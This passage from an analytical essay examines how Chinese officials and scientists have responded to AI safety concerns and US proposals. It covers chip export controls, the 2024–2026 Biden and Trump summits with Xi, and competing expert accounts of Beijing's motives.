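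The theory is mostly about control over companies and information, which may be why it does worse here. After DeepSeek's success, some of its employees reportedly had to surrender their passports, and provincial officials screened investors who wanted to meet its managers. These measures tighten control and protect secrets, but they don't make models safer. So the theory might correctly predict that Beijing will become stricter without predicting that it will do what Yao or Zeng want.

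In 2026, Sheehan described a different pattern in comments to ChinaTalk, based on how China dealt with the internet. The party first secures control of speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only then deals with the wider social effects. He dates the speech phase for AI to 2021 to 2023 and thinks the last phase is just starting, with the April 2026 rules on AI companions as an early example. This account doesn't depend on changes in the leadership's confidence, and it fits 2026 somewhat better. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, expects AI to eventually face something like the crackdown on internet companies.

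### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. In 2022, though, the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. Chips were still short in 2025, and the shortage may have delayed a DeepSeek model.

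These controls are the main reason Chinese officials distrust American talk of slowing down. Some analysts already see them as a slowdown that Washington has forced on one side, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In a Guardian interview relayed by the article, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China, after spending years narrowing the gap, was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

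But Beijing has slowed its own companies for the sake of national security. Gewirtz pointed out in May 2026 that Chinese regulators were stopping laboratories from buying the Nvidia chips they wanted, because the regulators worried about giving Washington leverage. This counts against the simplest version of The Economist's claim, since officials who feared falling behind more than anything would presumably have allowed the purchases.

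### The official talks

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to set up a dialogue between governments |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Spoken support for guardrails and human control |

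The Biden administration had to push for the first talks. Gewirtz recalled that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder", then realised it had little to lose. In Geneva the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, but the Chinese side was mostly diplomats, who had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

The nuclear agreement was the only concrete result of that period. It covers the most dangerous decision a leader could hand to a machine, but it does not limit how capable either country's AI can be. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years. The Trump administration initially mocked AI safety. Gewirtz thinks it changed its attitude only when Mythos showed that dangerous abilities already existed.

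After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors such as terrorists. Sheehan suspected this would interest Chinese officials less, because they don't think of China as besieged by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the party plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. He thinks officials have been calm about AI-assisted weapons mainly because they doubted AI added much to what attackers could already do. If so, more capable models should change officials' minds, though they may not if Sheehan is right.

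The September summit produced the incident channel, and Axios reported that the American side also announced a dialogue on AI, four months after the two presidents first agreed to one. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will achieve much. During the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. An incident channel is also useful only after something has gone wrong.

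Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should always stay under human control, as Thorbecke reported in December. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. By early December 2026, the two governments had a reporting channel and some compatible language, but no published commitment to limit what a model can do.

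### The scientists' part in the talks

The scientists have influenced relations with America mainly through unofficial meetings. The IDAIS group presented its red lines to Chinese officials in Beijing two months before the Geneva talks, but the delegation China sent to Geneva did not seem interested in discussing them. The group's London declaration, published a month before the May 2026 summit, put misuse by criminals and terrorists first, as Bessent did. Mythos is a more likely reason for the American agenda than the declaration, since it alarmed both the administration and the signatories.

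Foreign policy scholars have offered more detailed plans. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and proposes narrow steps instead, such as technical exchanges on testing models and joint exercises on AI risks. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers and have the two countries assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts similar cooperation, but not if China has to submit to assessments that America designs alone. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who speaks for CnAISDA, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

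### Tactics or shared interest

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing doesn't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In his account, written shortly before the May 2026 summit, Beijing mainly wants to close a gap with the United States that he put at eight months, and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites the complaints in Geneva about chip controls, and Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He also thinks that China lacks an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led within nine months to the first serious nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

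He proposes a narrow dialogue on safety combined with much tighter export controls. He argues that if America's lead grew to eighteen or twenty-four months, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would also fear being caught cheating.

McGuire's argument about verification is strong, since neither government has a reliable way to check what the other is training, but his prediction about pressure is much weaker. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Chinese leaders loosen rules and try to catch up when they feel behind, as they did after October 2022. More pressure could therefore make Chinese industry less careful before it led to a treaty, if it ever did. His view that Beijing is using the talks to obtain technology also fits badly with its decision to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, although Beijing may want the controls lifted and still prefer not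 to depend on Nvidia.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them. His colleague Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, because Framework 3.0 covers agents, cyberattacks and self-improvement. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that loss of control would endanger people in both countries, and that the leaders could start to create the time needed to deal with it.

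Experts do agree, but they can't sign treaties on behalf of their governments. According to ChinaTalk, Kyle Chan has argued that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic problem before it acts, as happened with climate policy. The talks so far fit that view better than either McGuire's or Tse's. Beijing has accepted steps that require it to give up almost nothing, and nobody has yet offered it a serious deal in which both countries make concessions.

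Sheehan's suggestion is more modest and probably more useful. He wants technical staff from both sides to compare, at a fairly general level, how they test models for severe risks. Chinese companies do far less of this testing than American ones, and he thinks this is because government compliance already takes up so much of their effort. Sharing test methods is difficult, though, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it.

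### The four questions

1. Did the wording or the proposal come from the scientists? Not in the official replies to Amodei, which repeated familiar complaints about containment and, in Guo's second statement, Xi's own words. Chen's article doesn't resemble the scientists' warnings either. The CICIR texts do, but they cite the UN secretary-general and the International AI Safety Report, so the warning seems to have reached security researchers at least partly from abroad.

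2. Was there a channel to the decision? The scientists had access to unofficial talks, and some policy advisers are interested in pacing. No published record shows any of them advising the Ministry of State Security or helping to draft the replies, and the first replies came out within two days.

3. Which body gained, and which resisted? The Ministry of State Security gained a more prominent voice on AI, and it would presumably like a part in the supervision platform that Chen proposed. The foreign ministry and state media led the resistance to Amodei's plan. Security officials are not on record as opposing domestic rules for advanced models, and Chen asked for more supervision. The Economist's picture of security officials and worried scientists on opposite sides is therefore misleading about regulation inside China, though closer to the truth about slowing down.

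4. What other cause could explain the result? Chip controls and the wording of Amodei's essay would have been enough for a hostile reply, even if every security official in Beijing had agreed with Yao. Many Chinese companies and officials also thought that the danger was still far off. A better test of their priorities would be an offer to slow down on equal terms, without new controls on China, and no American government has made one.
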